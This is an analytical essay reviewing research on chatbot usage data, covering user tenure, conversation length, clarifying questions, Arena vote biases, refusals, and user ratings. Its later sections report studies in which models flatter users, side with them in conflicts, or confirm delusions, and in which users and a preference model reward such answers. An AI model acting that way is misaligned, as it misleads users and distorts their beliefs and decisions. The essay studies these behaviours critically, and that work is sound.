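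Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 WildChat users from their early sessions, covering 139,535 sessions between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated what the user wanted in the first prompt of each session from the wording around it. In "please write a Python program", for example, the request is for the program, and "please" is part of the wording. They then used a language model to turn each piece of text into a list of numbers, to measure how much prompts differed from one another.

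Users kept bringing new requests but soon stopped trying new wordings. According to curves fitted to each trend among the 2,032 most regular users, a typical user had made about four kinds of request and used two kinds of wording by the fifth session. By the twentieth, the user had made about 14 kinds of request but used only three or four kinds of wording. When the researchers shuffled each user's sessions into a random order, the narrowing over time almost disappeared, so it wasn't simply a result of counting more sessions.

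Users' wording didn't become more alike over time either. The average distance between different users' prompts stayed at about 0.156, compared with 0.08 to 0.11 between successive prompts from the same user. If experience taught everyone the same better way of asking, their wording should have converged. The researchers conclude that designers should be cautious about assuming users are always learning.

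This counts against one version of learning by doing, in which people keep refining their phrasing for months. It is much weaker evidence against other versions, because the analysis excluded background text that users pasted in and everything after the first prompt. Experienced users might do better by attaching the right document or pointing out a bad answer, and the analysis would miss both. The data also include no measure of success, so a user who settled on one wording in the third session may have settled on a very good one.

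Users' habits could also change when the model changes. Zhu and colleagues found that 246 users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to vary their wording again. A Claude user with a year's tenure in February 2026 had seen several new models come out, and may have experimented this way more than once.

#### Who stays

The same study found that people who varied their wording more in their first few sessions kept using the service for longer. The researchers measured variety as the average distance between a user's first three, four or five wordings, then estimated how many more days the user would remain active. Each extra 0.01 of distance was associated with about 5 to 6% more days, and an extra 0.1 with 58 to 77% more, depending on how many early sessions they counted.

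The people who stayed already differed from those who left within their first few sessions, before either group could have had much practice, which supports part of the survivorship argument. A sample of long-standing users would contain more people who had experimented early on. The logs don't record whether anyone got better answers, so they can't show that these people did.

The researchers say that their data can't support causal conclusions, so the study doesn't show that experimenting with wording makes people stay. Someone whose job involves many different problems has reasons both to phrase things differently and to come back. The link could also come from how the study identified users. It grouped sessions by anonymised IP address, so a school or office sharing one address could look like a single user with very varied wording and a long history.

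The researchers did try to separate habit from personality in another part of the study. Users who wrote "please" in one of their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. The researchers argue that early use itself affects later use, because the link remained after they allowed for each user's general tendency to write "please". But their model treats that tendency as unrelated to whether the user wrote "please" early on, which is hard to believe because polite people are polite in their first session too. Tenure has the same problem, since a trait users already had can look like something they learned from using the product.

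### Following the same users

If Anthropic compared each user with the same person six months earlier, stable differences such as profession or education would not affect the comparison. It could also test directly for survivorship by taking everyone who joined in a given month and comparing the early conversations of those who stayed and those who left. In the invented example, the stayers would have succeeded 72.5% of the time in their first week and the leavers 60%. Six months later the stayers would still succeed 72.5% of the time, which would show that the gap did not come from learning.

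Claude may also improve while users gain experience, because the company may release a better model in that time. Suppose a group of users' success rate rises from 70% to 75% between August and February. Newcomers have had no time to learn, so comparing newcomers in each month gives an estimate of how much of the rise came from the model. If newcomers succeeded 64% of the time in August and 67% in February, the model seems to account for three of the five percentage points and learning for two.

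That calculation assumes that the newcomers in February were as capable as those in August. If the Super Bowl advertisements brought in people who would do two points worse with any model, the model must have improved by five points for newcomers' scores to rise by three, which leaves no gain to attribute to learning. The same records fit both accounts, and following users for longer would still require an assumption about the newcomers.

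Changes in what users ask and how they ask it can also distort measured success rates. A user who has come to trust Claude may bring it harder problems, so her success rate stays flat while her skill grows. If her style changes in ways the judge happens to favour, her recorded success will rise even if the answers stay the same. Any learning measured would apply only to users who stayed, and some of them may have stayed because they were improving.

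Anthropic seems to have most of what it would need for such a study. In its next Economic Index report, which uses data from spring 2026, Anthropic says it sampled conversations every day instead of for one week at a time. It also linked about 9,700 survey respondents to up to 20 of their own sessions each. But the report's main text doesn't revisit whether long-standing users succeed more often.

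Anthropic's later post on outside access, from August 2026, doesn't return to it either. The post describes three outside projects that used conversations from April and May to study how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it, and how much time coding agents save. It also mentions the company's own research on "Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise", but gives no results from it.

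The spring report uses tenure once, in an analysis of why people who delegate more to Claude are more optimistic about their jobs. To check whether enthusiasm for AI explained the link, the researchers used tenure as a stand-in for enthusiasm because "it captures early versus later adopters". In March, the company had offered tenure as possible evidence of learning.

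## What longer and more iterative conversations show

A follow-up message can change an answer directly, while the age of an account cannot. The number of turns is still an ambiguous measure of engagement, because very different conversations can have the same number. A user may send eight messages because each answer suggests a useful next step, because the first seven answers were wrong, or because the chat is fun. A user who sends only one message may have gotten what they needed or given up.

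### What a long conversation can mean

In *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), 25 college students submitted 194 usable ChatGPT conversations over two weeks, with notes on the purpose and outcome and a satisfaction rating. The researchers counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated that they hadn't reached their goal. By this measure, 30% of conversations with at least one follow-up failed, compared with 12% of those with a single message. Failed conversations averaged 6.1 user messages and successful ones 3.1.

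Ojewale and colleagues interpret long interactions as a sign of difficulty rather than productive use. Bad answers probably explain much of the pattern, because users continue the conversation to correct them. After a long coding session, one student wrote, "I felt like it was too much work to continue troubleshooting so I stopped."

Still, 70% of the conversations with follow-ups didn't fail, and what a follow-up means seems to depend on the task. Students sent follow-ups in 69% of conversations about writing and the same share of those about planning and advice, but 27% of the writing conversations failed, compared with 11.5% of the planning ones. The sample may also exaggerate the difference between long and short chats, because the researchers asked for conversations worth reflecting on, and a student who gave up after one useless reply may not have thought it worth reporting.

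People can also keep talking because they are attached to the chatbot. Some of the users in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This is only a correlation, but ranking users by number of turns would put these people near the top.

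Conversation length also depends on the model. In *ConDABench* (2025), a test of data analysis through conversation, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5-preview needed much longer conversations than some other models to reach similarly high accuracy, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had long conversations and lower accuracy. Newer models tended to succeed in fewer turns, so a user who switches to a better model may send fewer messages and get better answers. Counting words instead of turns doesn't remove the model's effect on length. In the simulated customer complaints of *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), GPT-4o wrote the longest replies in fairly short conversations, and Llama 3.3 70B wrote the shortest replies in some of the longest conversations. Neither longer replies nor longer conversations necessarily meant more progress towards resolving the complaint.

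### The AI Fluency Index

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of long conversations. It covers 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from 20 to 26 January 2026, all with several exchanges. Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller, two professors working with Anthropic, had listed 24 behaviours that they consider part of using AI well, 11 of which are visible in a chat. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled each of these 11 as present or absent in each conversation.

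Iteration, one of the 11 fluency behaviours, means building on earlier exchanges to refine the work instead of accepting the first response and moving on to a new task. It appeared in 85.7% of the conversations. Those conversations contained an average of 2.67 other fluency behaviours, compared with 1.33 in the rest. Users in them were also 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context.

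Anthropic's phrase "2.67 additional fluency behaviors" refers to the average number of behaviours besides iteration in iterative conversations, compared with 1.33 in the rest. The published rates rule out the other reading, that iterative conversations had 2.67 more than the rest. The rates for the ten other behaviours add up to 2.47 per conversation, which is close to the average of 2.67 and 1.33 weighted by the number of conversations in each group.

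These figures all describe what users did, and the Index doesn't measure whether Claude's answers were correct or whether users achieved their goals. A user who questions Claude's reasoning may catch a mistake, or may talk Claude out of a correct answer. Anthropic nevertheless advises people to stay in the conversation, treat the first response as a starting point and push back on anything that seems wrong. This may be good advice, but the Index didn't test it, and models can lose accuracy over many turns.

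The sample also can't show whether iterating works better than writing a good first prompt, because it excludes conversations with only one exchange. Those include conversations where the first prompt was so precise that Claude answered it perfectly and the user left.

#### Conversations that produce something

In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as code, a document or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations gave Claude more direction but checked its work less. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, 14.5 points more likely to specify a format and 13.4 points more likely to provide examples. They were also 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

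Anthropic offers three explanations. Users may treat work that looks finished as finished. Factual precision may matter less for these tasks than appearance or function, as in designing a user interface. Or users may check the result elsewhere, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. The last explanation is especially plausible for code, because running it is usually a better test than asking Claude to explain it.

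Users iterated in 94.1% of conversations that produced an artifact, compared with 84.5% of the others. Iteration and checking go together in the sample as a whole, but users who produced artifacts iterated more and checked less. For example, a user can repeatedly change the colours and headings of a report without checking its figures.

### More turns give more chances

A long conversation gives the user more opportunities to do almost anything. If a behaviour has probability $p$ at each turn, independently of the other turns, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ turns is

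$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If users have a 10% chance of showing a behaviour at each turn, it appears in 19% of two-turn conversations and 57% of eight-turn ones. An analyst who recorded only whether it occurred would find it three times as often in the long conversations, even though users were equally likely to show it at any given turn.

The Index recorded behaviours in this way, and conversations with iteration are probably longer than those without. Anthropic doesn't report the number of turns, but rearranging the formula shows how much longer the iterative conversations would have to be for extra chances alone to produce each gap. The last column of the table gives the result, assuming for simplicity that all conversations in a group are the same length.

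| Behaviour | With iteration | Without iteration | Times as many turns needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifies goal | 54.5% | 30.9% | 2.1 |
| Specifies format | 32.4% | 16.1% | 2.2 |
| Provides examples | 44.4% | 21.8% | 2.4 |
| Identifies missing context | 22.8% | 5.7% | 4.4 |
| Questions reasoning | 17.9% | 3.2% | 6.1 |

If iterative conversations were a little over twice as long as the others, the extra turns could account for most of the gap in how often users state goals, specify formats and give examples. They would explain much less of the gap in how often users identify missing context and question the model's reasoning. The calculation overestimates the effect of length on stating goals, because it assumes users are equally likely to state a goal at every turn, when they usually do so at the start.

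The definition of iteration probably accounts for some of the rest. A user who writes "your third step doesn't follow, please redo it" is both questioning Claude's reasoning and refining the work. A user who accepts each answer and moves on to a new task has few chances to do either. Anthropic acknowledges that overlap between behaviours is a limitation of its yes-or-no method.

More careful users may still account for some of the gap. The comparison by tenure showed that long-standing Claude users build on answers over several turns slightly more often than newer ones, and they may differ in other ways. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether one behaviour causes another or whether both have another cause, such as the complexity of the task. It plans to study whether encouraging people to iterate makes them evaluate answers more critically.

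Counting behaviours per turn would remove the simplest form of the problem, but survivorship bias would remain because the people still writing at turn eight are those who didn't leave earlier.

### When the model's questions change the user

Reverse causation can occur even when the model's answer isn't bad. If the model asks a question, the user may write a longer reply, and a researcher who measures engagement by counting words or turns will then record that user as more engaged.

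#### Curiosity-oriented questions in chat logs

Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, looked for this pattern in four public collections of conversations: WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareGPT and OASST1. They separated "curiosity-oriented" questions, which invite the user to explore or reflect, such as "What assumptions are you making?", from questions that manage the task or the chat, such as "Would you like me to continue?" They don't claim that a model that asks curiosity-oriented questions feels curious.

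The researchers paired each curiosity-oriented question with another kind of question from the same model family on the same broad topic. They chose the closest match on features such as the length of the user's previous message, the length of the assistant's reply and the position in the conversation. They then compared what the users wrote next, using a regression to adjust for the remaining differences in these features.

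In the regression, users' replies to curiosity-oriented questions were about 11 words longer in WildChat, 6 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 3 in ShareGPT. The share of replies in which an LLM judge found curiosity was also 9.5 to 13.7 percentage points higher. But users didn't consistently ask more questions of their own. The share of replies containing a question rose by 2 points in WildChat and fell by 3.5 in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

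The result was weaker in OASST1, where replies were not any longer and the gap in the judge's scores was only 1.5 points. OASST1 is an odd comparison because people wrote the assistant's side of the conversation as well as the user's. The weak result could mean that people respond differently to questions from other people, or it could come from the small sample of 468 matched pairs.

The other three collections don't show that the questions caused the richer replies, because an engaged user may also prompt a model to ask better questions. In WildChat, 57% of the model questions that followed a user's "why" or "how" request were curiosity-oriented. Matching didn't remove all such differences. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, users who received curiosity-oriented questions had already been writing longer messages than their matches, by about half a standard deviation. In WildChat, the assistant's messages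 were longer by 0.8 standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, any difference above 0.1 is a sign of imbalance.

The regression adjusts for these features, but not for the user's interest in the subject, which nobody measured. The matching also used total conversation length, including turns after the question. If a good question keeps people talking, matching on total length hides part of its effect.

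Any effect may also be brief. When the researchers judged curiosity in the next five user messages, the group that had received curiosity-oriented questions scored lower for the first three messages, the same on the fourth and 1.4 points higher on the fifth. Every confidence interval included zero, so chance is a simpler explanation for the late lead, which the researchers call an encouraging sign. The lower score on the first message contradicts the matched comparison, though the researchers used a different sample and judge and a broader definition of curiosity.

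Borah and colleagues describe their results as adjusted associations and say that controlled experiments would be necessary to establish cause.

#### An experiment with clarifying questions

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, ran an experiment in which 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as planning a trip or choosing a flat. The assistant asked half of them two clarifying questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the other half straight away.

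The researchers wrote the opening request and assembled every answer from prepared paragraphs, so the participants' skill at prompting could not affect the result. Each participant received three answers, one correct and two that each deliberately broke a stated requirement. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it themselves, and a flawed answer respected that choice but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

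| | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Participants who had answered questions spent less time on the answers and accepted more of them, both correct and flawed. The gap between their acceptance rates for correct and flawed answers was 24 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the other group. So the questions made people more accepting without making them noticeably better at telling good answers from bad ones. Participants also felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although their general trust in the assistant didn't change significantly.

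There is weaker evidence that participants who got questions overlooked more flaws. They named the planted flaw in 30% of flawed answers, compared with 38% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference within the group that got questions was clearer. These participants named the flaw 23% of the time when it was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, compared with 37% when it was elsewhere. They may have assumed that once they had settled one detail with the assistant, the rest of that decision was settled too.

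Zheng and colleagues controlled whether the assistant asked questions, so their design supports a causal reading. The study of chat logs doesn't, because whether the assistant asked questions in those chats depended on the conversation, including how engaged the user already was.

The experiment shows the combined effect of asking questions and tailoring answers. The question group got answers that followed the preferences they had just stated, while the other group got answers that followed randomly chosen preferences. The question group's extra satisfaction may therefore partly reflect answers that really did fit better. They may also have read faster because the questions had familiarized them with the options. The choice of flat or lock had no consequences for participants, and people might check more carefully when the decision is their own.

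Two thirds of the answers broke a requirement the user had stated, whether or not the assistant had asked questions first. In a usage log, however, the group that was asked questions would appear more engaged before the answer, because they had told the assistant more about what they wanted. They would also appear better served, because they were more satisfied and requested changes to 40% of answers, compared with 54% in the other group.

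## What users reward when they rate an answer

People who had answered an assistant's clarifying questions were more satisfied with its answers but no better at telling good answers from bad ones. Something other than correctness had raised their approval. Researchers have used votes between pairs of answers, experiments and users' ratings of real chats to look for features that raise approval in this way.

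### Votes between two answers

Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena, collects preference votes. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie. These votes avoid some of the problems with thumbs ratings because one person judges both answers to the same prompt, so a generous visitor or an easy prompt helps both models.

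The site turned these votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number for its strength. If two chat models have strengths $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a lead of 0.4 in strength gives the stronger model about a 60% chance. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The method can also compare models that were never paired directly. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so A should beat C about 69% of the time.

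Here, a chat model's strength, $\theta$, measures only its ability to win votes. A model can have a high $\theta$ because it is right more often or because its answers look more thorough.

### Length, formatting and citations

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), who worked on the Arena, tried to separate style from substance in *Does Style Matter?* They added the differences in style between the two answers to the formula:

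$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j + \sum_k \beta_k x_k)}}$$

Each $x_k$ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and $\beta_k$ is that feature's weight in the vote. For length, they divided the difference by the sum of the two lengths, so an answer of 600 tokens (words or parts of words) against one of 400 gives 0.2. They then rescaled each feature so that one unit was one standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers typically differ.

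The coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the votes. The same advantage in headers would win 50.6%. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Newer models have replaced all five, but the site kept the method and later made the adjusted ranking its default.

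The adjustment can also remove credit that a model deserves. Suppose voters care about how complete an answer is, with weight $\delta$, and about length for its own sake, with weight $\beta$. If completeness rises with length at a rate $\gamma$, a regression that includes only length will give it a coefficient of roughly

$$\beta + \gamma\delta$$

With $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = \delta = 0.5$, the coefficient is 0.25, almost exactly the published 0.249, even though these imaginary voters don't care about length. A model that writes longer answers because it covers more would then lose credit for the extra coverage. We can't tell from votes alone how much of the 0.249 comes from coverage rather than length itself. To find out, someone would have to pad answers without adding content and see whether they won more often.

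The adjusted ranking doesn't measure accuracy alone either, because a confident tone or a compliment to the user can also win votes, and $\theta$ still includes the effect of any feature left out of the regression.

Citations are a harder case because they are supposed to be evidence of accuracy. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web. Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims. This is a correlation, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. But voters who don't open the links can't tell whether the pages support the claims.

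### A false answer or no answer

Voters also penalise models that decline to answer. Nahar and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis of Chatbot Arena by Stefan Pasch, which found a substantial penalty for refusals on ethical grounds. Their own experiment looked instead at refusals in which the assistant says it cannot answer a factual question.

The participants, 599 adults in the United States, each saw 18 questions with one answer per question. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and included whether spicy food causes ulcers and whether lawyers may lie for their clients. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a true and a false answer to each question in advance, both two short sentences long. Because the true and false answers had the same format, length and layout could hardly affect the comparison.

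One group got no refusals. The other four got either two or four refusals among the 18 responses, with or without a brief reason such as "as I found conflicting information." Participants rated their satisfaction with every response from 1 to 5, and the accuracy of every response except the refusals. The table gives the group averages, as a range where there were several groups.

| Response | Satisfaction | Perceived accuracy |
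|---|---|---|
| True answer | 3.7 to 3.8 | 3.9 to 4.0 |
| False answer | 3.0 to 3.1 | 3.1 to 3.2 |
| Refusal with a reason, 2 in 18 | 1.9 | not asked |
| Refusal with a reason, 4 in 18 | 1.4 | not asked |
| Refusal without a reason | 1.2 | not asked |

Accuracy mattered to participants, but getting any answer mattered more. They rated true answers 0.7 to 0.8 points higher for satisfaction than false ones, and false answers 1.1 to 1.8 points higher than refusals.

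On these figures, an assistant that doesn't know the answer always pleases people more by guessing than by refusing. If its guess has probability $p$ of being right, average satisfaction is about $3.0 + 0.8p$. Even a guess that is certain to be wrong scores about 3.0, well above the 1.9 for the kind of refusal users rated highest.

Nahar and colleagues argue that people can't have preferred false answers simply because they mistook them for true ones, since they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. They did so on average, but they still rated the false answers slightly above the middle of the accuracy scale, so they evidently believed many of them. Someone who thinks an answer is probably right has an obvious reason to prefer it to a refusal. To conclude that people knowingly prefer a false answer to none, we would need to know how satisfied they were with the answers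 they recognised as false, and the averages don't show that.

The researchers asked participants afterwards whether, in general, they would rather get some answer from an AI system than none. The average response was 3.0, around the middle of the scale, though participants had just rated false answers far above refusals.

Giving a reason for refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.2 to 1.9 when refusals were rare. When refusals were twice as common, the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

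#### One answer or the whole system

At the end, participants rated the assistant as a whole on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. These ratings didn't differ significantly between the five groups. A developer who looked only at ratings of single answers would conclude that users strongly dislike refusals, but ratings of the whole system show hardly any objection. The effect of refusals on average satisfaction across all 18 responses falls between the two. The average was 3.38 for the group with no refusals and 3.21 for the group with two explained refusals, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

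The assistant's refusals didn't make its other answers more credible. Participants rated the accuracy of those answers about the same whether or not it had admitted that it couldn't answer other questions.

Participants also estimated how confident the assistant was in each response, from 0 to 100%. Their estimates were about 46 points higher for answers than for refusals, and about 10 points higher for true answers than for false ones. People who thought the assistant was more confident in a response also tended to be more satisfied with it (average correlation 0.56). Sounding confident may make people more satisfied, or people may assume the assistant was confident when they like its answer.

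#### Differences between the people rating

Different people can rate the same answers differently. Before the experiment, the researchers measured each participant's "need for cognitive closure", a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. People high on this scale were somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones, rating true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points among people low on it. They also rated the assistant that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. If heavy users of a chat model differ from light users in this trait, the two groups' ratings will differ even when the answers don't.

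The participants in the experiment hadn't chosen the questions and had no use for the answers. A person deciding whether to take two medicines together might be much happier to hear that the assistant isn't sure. Real assistants can also soften a refusal by giving a partial answer or suggesting where to look, and users can rephrase the question. The experiment allowed none of this, so it probably overstates how much people dislike an assistant admitting it doesn't know in ordinary use.

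### Advice that takes the user's side

Many people ask chat models questions that don't have a factual answer, such as who is to blame for a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two experiments with 1,604 people in total, they compared sycophantic responses with responses less ready to side with the user. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model.

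Participants rated the sycophantic responses higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. The quality ratings don't measure how well the advice served participants, because they had heard only their own side of the story and hadn't yet seen the results of following the advice.

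The greater willingness to return affects any comparison between frequent and occasional users. If flattery makes people both more satisfied and more likely to come back, frequent users will appear more satisfied in a log. This would be reverse causation, and could happen without any improvement in accuracy. The experiments measured people's intentions, so they don't show how often people would actually return.

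### Ratings of chats that could mislead the user

Experiments can isolate one feature of an answer, but their participants are usually paid. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined voluntary ratings instead. Of the 563,612 Claude interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, 79.8% were rated thumbs up.

They wanted to know how users rated chats with "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each kind of risk as none, mild, moderate or severe:

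- For beliefs, a severe case is one in which Claude confirms a delusion, for example by replying "CONFIRMED" to a user who thinks he is under surveillance.
- For value judgments, the user relies on Claude for moral verdicts, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- For actions, the user hands over personal decisions, for example by having Claude write messages to a romantic interest and sending them word for word.

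Chats with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs up than the 79.8% baseline, and the researchers found consistent patterns across topics. This consistency matters because OpenAI's study of ChatGPT had found that personal conversations get better ratings than technical ones, so topic could otherwise have explained the whole difference.

Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from December 2025, but they often involve long conversations. Claude's summaries of that sample describe groups of conversations with 30 to 50 or more exchanges about imagined persecution, and others with 50 to 100 or more spent scripting romantic messages. Like the users in the study of delusional spirals, these people would rank near the top by number of turns. If they rate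 their chats as favourably as people in the rated sample did, they would also seem to be among the best-served users.

#### How strong the evidence is

Users choose whether to leave a rating, and Anthropic notes in its summary of the research that they may be more likely to rate chats that were especially helpful or especially bad. The higher share of thumbs up could partly reflect who chose to rate.

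Timing is another possible explanation. The share of thumbs up in the whole sample rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and chats with moderate or severe risk also became more common, especially from about June 2025. If all the risky chats had come from June onwards, when the average share was about 83%, their share would have been about three points above the 79.8% baseline even if users rated them exactly like any other chat. The effect of timing must be smaller than that, because risky chats occurred throughout the period. The researchers describe a check by topic but not one by month.

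The method of finding risky chats may also favour happy users. Before the detailed grading, a smaller model screened out conversations with no apparent risk. It was instructed to look for users who didn't push back, who accepted guidance without question, or who showed gratitude "disproportionate to service provided". These users are presumably more likely to click thumbs up, whatever the quality of the answer. Some of the association between risk and approval may therefore come from how the chats were selected.

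The grades were also approximate. When Sharma and colleagues compared them with human labels, over 95% were within one level of the human's choice. The scale had only four levels, so a mild case could be graded as moderate, which was the cutoff for the comparison. They also treated each rating as applying to the whole conversation, but a user may have clicked thumbs up for a helpful last reply, long after the exchange that Claude flagged.

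These problems make it hard to say how much users prefer such chats. The data are stronger evidence against the idea that users notice the risk and dislike it. If they did, the flagged chats should have had a lower share of thumbs up than the rest.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at whether topics became more popular in the months when they carried more risk. The correlation between a topic's monthly share of rated interactions and its rate of risky chats was 0.92 for mental health and psychology and −0.92 for software development. This adds little evidence, because two quantities that both rise over 14 months will be strongly correlated even if they are unrelated. The researchers also caution that users might dislike risky answers in every topic but mind them least in a few, which would then gain share as models became riskier.

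#### When harm seems to have occurred

Some conversations contained signs that a risk had become real. For example, a user might come back to say that she had sent the message Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. The researchers call these cases "actualized". The share of thumbs up was substantially below the baseline when the apparent harm was to the user's value judgments or actions, but above it when the apparent harm was to the user's beliefs.

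Part of this contrast follows from how the researchers identified the cases. The signs of distorted values or actions often include regret, which helps explain why these users were less satisfied. The signs of distorted beliefs include statements such as "you've opened my eyes", which express approval. A person who has adopted a false belief doesn't know it is false, so they have no reason to give a thumbs down.

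According to Anthropic's summary, users tend to rate these chats poorly when they appear to have acted on Claude's output, but users with distorted beliefs are an exception. Some of them had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of those beliefs, and users in this group still rated their chats favourably. The summary's early statement of the pattern omits this exception and so is too broad.

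The lower ratings also depend on the user returning to the same conversation to express regret. Many users may never do so, which is one reason Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual harm are probably too low.

#### A model trained to predict preferences

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use to score answers during training. Theirs was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its training was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

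The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 generate 3,600 conversations, each ending with a user asking for something like confirmation of a doubtful belief or a decision about what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering answer and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each of them 32 times. Opus then judged whether each answer was disempowering.

The test used *best-of-N sampling*, in which the preference model scores $N$ answers to the same prompt and the highest-scoring one is selected. Disempowering answers should be selected more often as $N$ grows if the preference model favours them, and less often if it disfavours them. For comparison, the researchers included an artificial scorer that avoided disempowering answers whenever possible and another that chose them whenever possible. If half of all answers to a prompt are disempowering, the first scorer selects one only when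 all $N$ are disempowering, which for $N = 4$ happens about 6% of the time ($0.5^4$).

With the real preference model, choosing from more answers didn't substantially raise or lower the share of disempowering ones. The model therefore didn't show the strong preference for such answers that the thumbs ratings might lead one to expect, but it also gave little protection against them. This result isn't directly comparable with the thumbs ratings, because the prompts were artificial and the preference model was trained for more than user approval. Sharma and colleagues also found that the judge sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference, and sometimes to answers with identical advice only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

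#### Wanting to be told what to do

One published example shows how hard it is to decide whether such a preference is a problem. A user has a report due at five o'clock, hasn't eaten by early afternoon and can't concentrate. They ask the model to "just decide for me". In one answer, the model tells them to stop, eat whatever is within reach and then work for 45 minutes. In the other, it also suggests eating first, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks which option sounds more doable. The preference model scored the first answer, which was labelled as disempowering, at 0.838 and the second at −0.139.

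Many people would say the first answer is better, since the user asked for a decision and got a sensible one. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself, and they acknowledge that the preferences they found "could also reflect a robust human desire to defer". A tired, hungry user may want to hand over a small decision, be satisfied when rating the answer, and still be glad of it later. Someone who asks for a break-up message may also want to defer and be satisfied when they give the draft a thumbs up, but wish the next morning that they had written it themselves.

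## How often a satisfied rating goes with a failed task

People reward long answers, definite answers and answers that take their side. To measure how often the answers they approve of are wrong, researchers need to know whether each conversation was satisfying and whether the task succeeded according to an independent check. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study of customer-service agents at Amazon, recorded both. In 57.5% of the conversations that human raters found satisfying, the agent had failed the customer's task.

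### Why the base rate matters

We can't tell from that figure whether satisfaction is a good or bad sign without knowing how often the other conversations failed. The study's published totals are enough to work out all four combinations of satisfaction and task success. A conversation counts as satisfying if its average rating was at least 5 out of 7.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total | Failure rate |
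|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying | 17 | 23 | 40 | 57.5% |
| Not satisfying | 47 | 63 | 110 | 57.3% |
| All | 64 | 86 | 150 | 57.3% |

Someone who picked 40 of these conversations blindfolded would also expect to pick about 23 failures. The useful quantity is therefore a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{failed} \mid \text{satisfying})}{P(\text{failed})}$$

The ratio of the failure rate among satisfied users to the rate among all users is almost exactly 1 here, and a ratio of 1 means that the rating carries no information about failure. If 30% of a travel chatbot's satisfied users had failed to change their booking, compared with 60% of all its users, the ratio would be 0.5 and satisfaction would be good evidence of success. If 10% of a recipe chatbot's satisfied users got a wrong measurement, and so did 10% of all its users, satisfaction would be useless as evidence even though the failure rate is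 low.

### How the study worked

Companies often test a new agent cheaply before release by having one language model play the customer and another score the transcript. They then release the version with the higher average score. Bodhwani and colleagues tested whether these scores matched what happened to the order or booking. They used τ²-bench, a public set of retail and airline tasks in which the agent can look up and change records in a mock database. After each conversation, a program compares the database with what it should contain. On some retail tasks, a language model also checks part of the result, but this rarely changed the outcome.

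The main experiment produced about 3,700 conversations with 25 agent configurations, using models from six companies. The 150 transcripts that people rated apparently come from a separate set, because the study lists their ratings under 12 configurations of a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had deliberately weakened four of those 12 configurations, for example by limiting the number of steps the agent could take. Three people rated each transcript without knowing which configuration had produced it or whether the task had succeeded.

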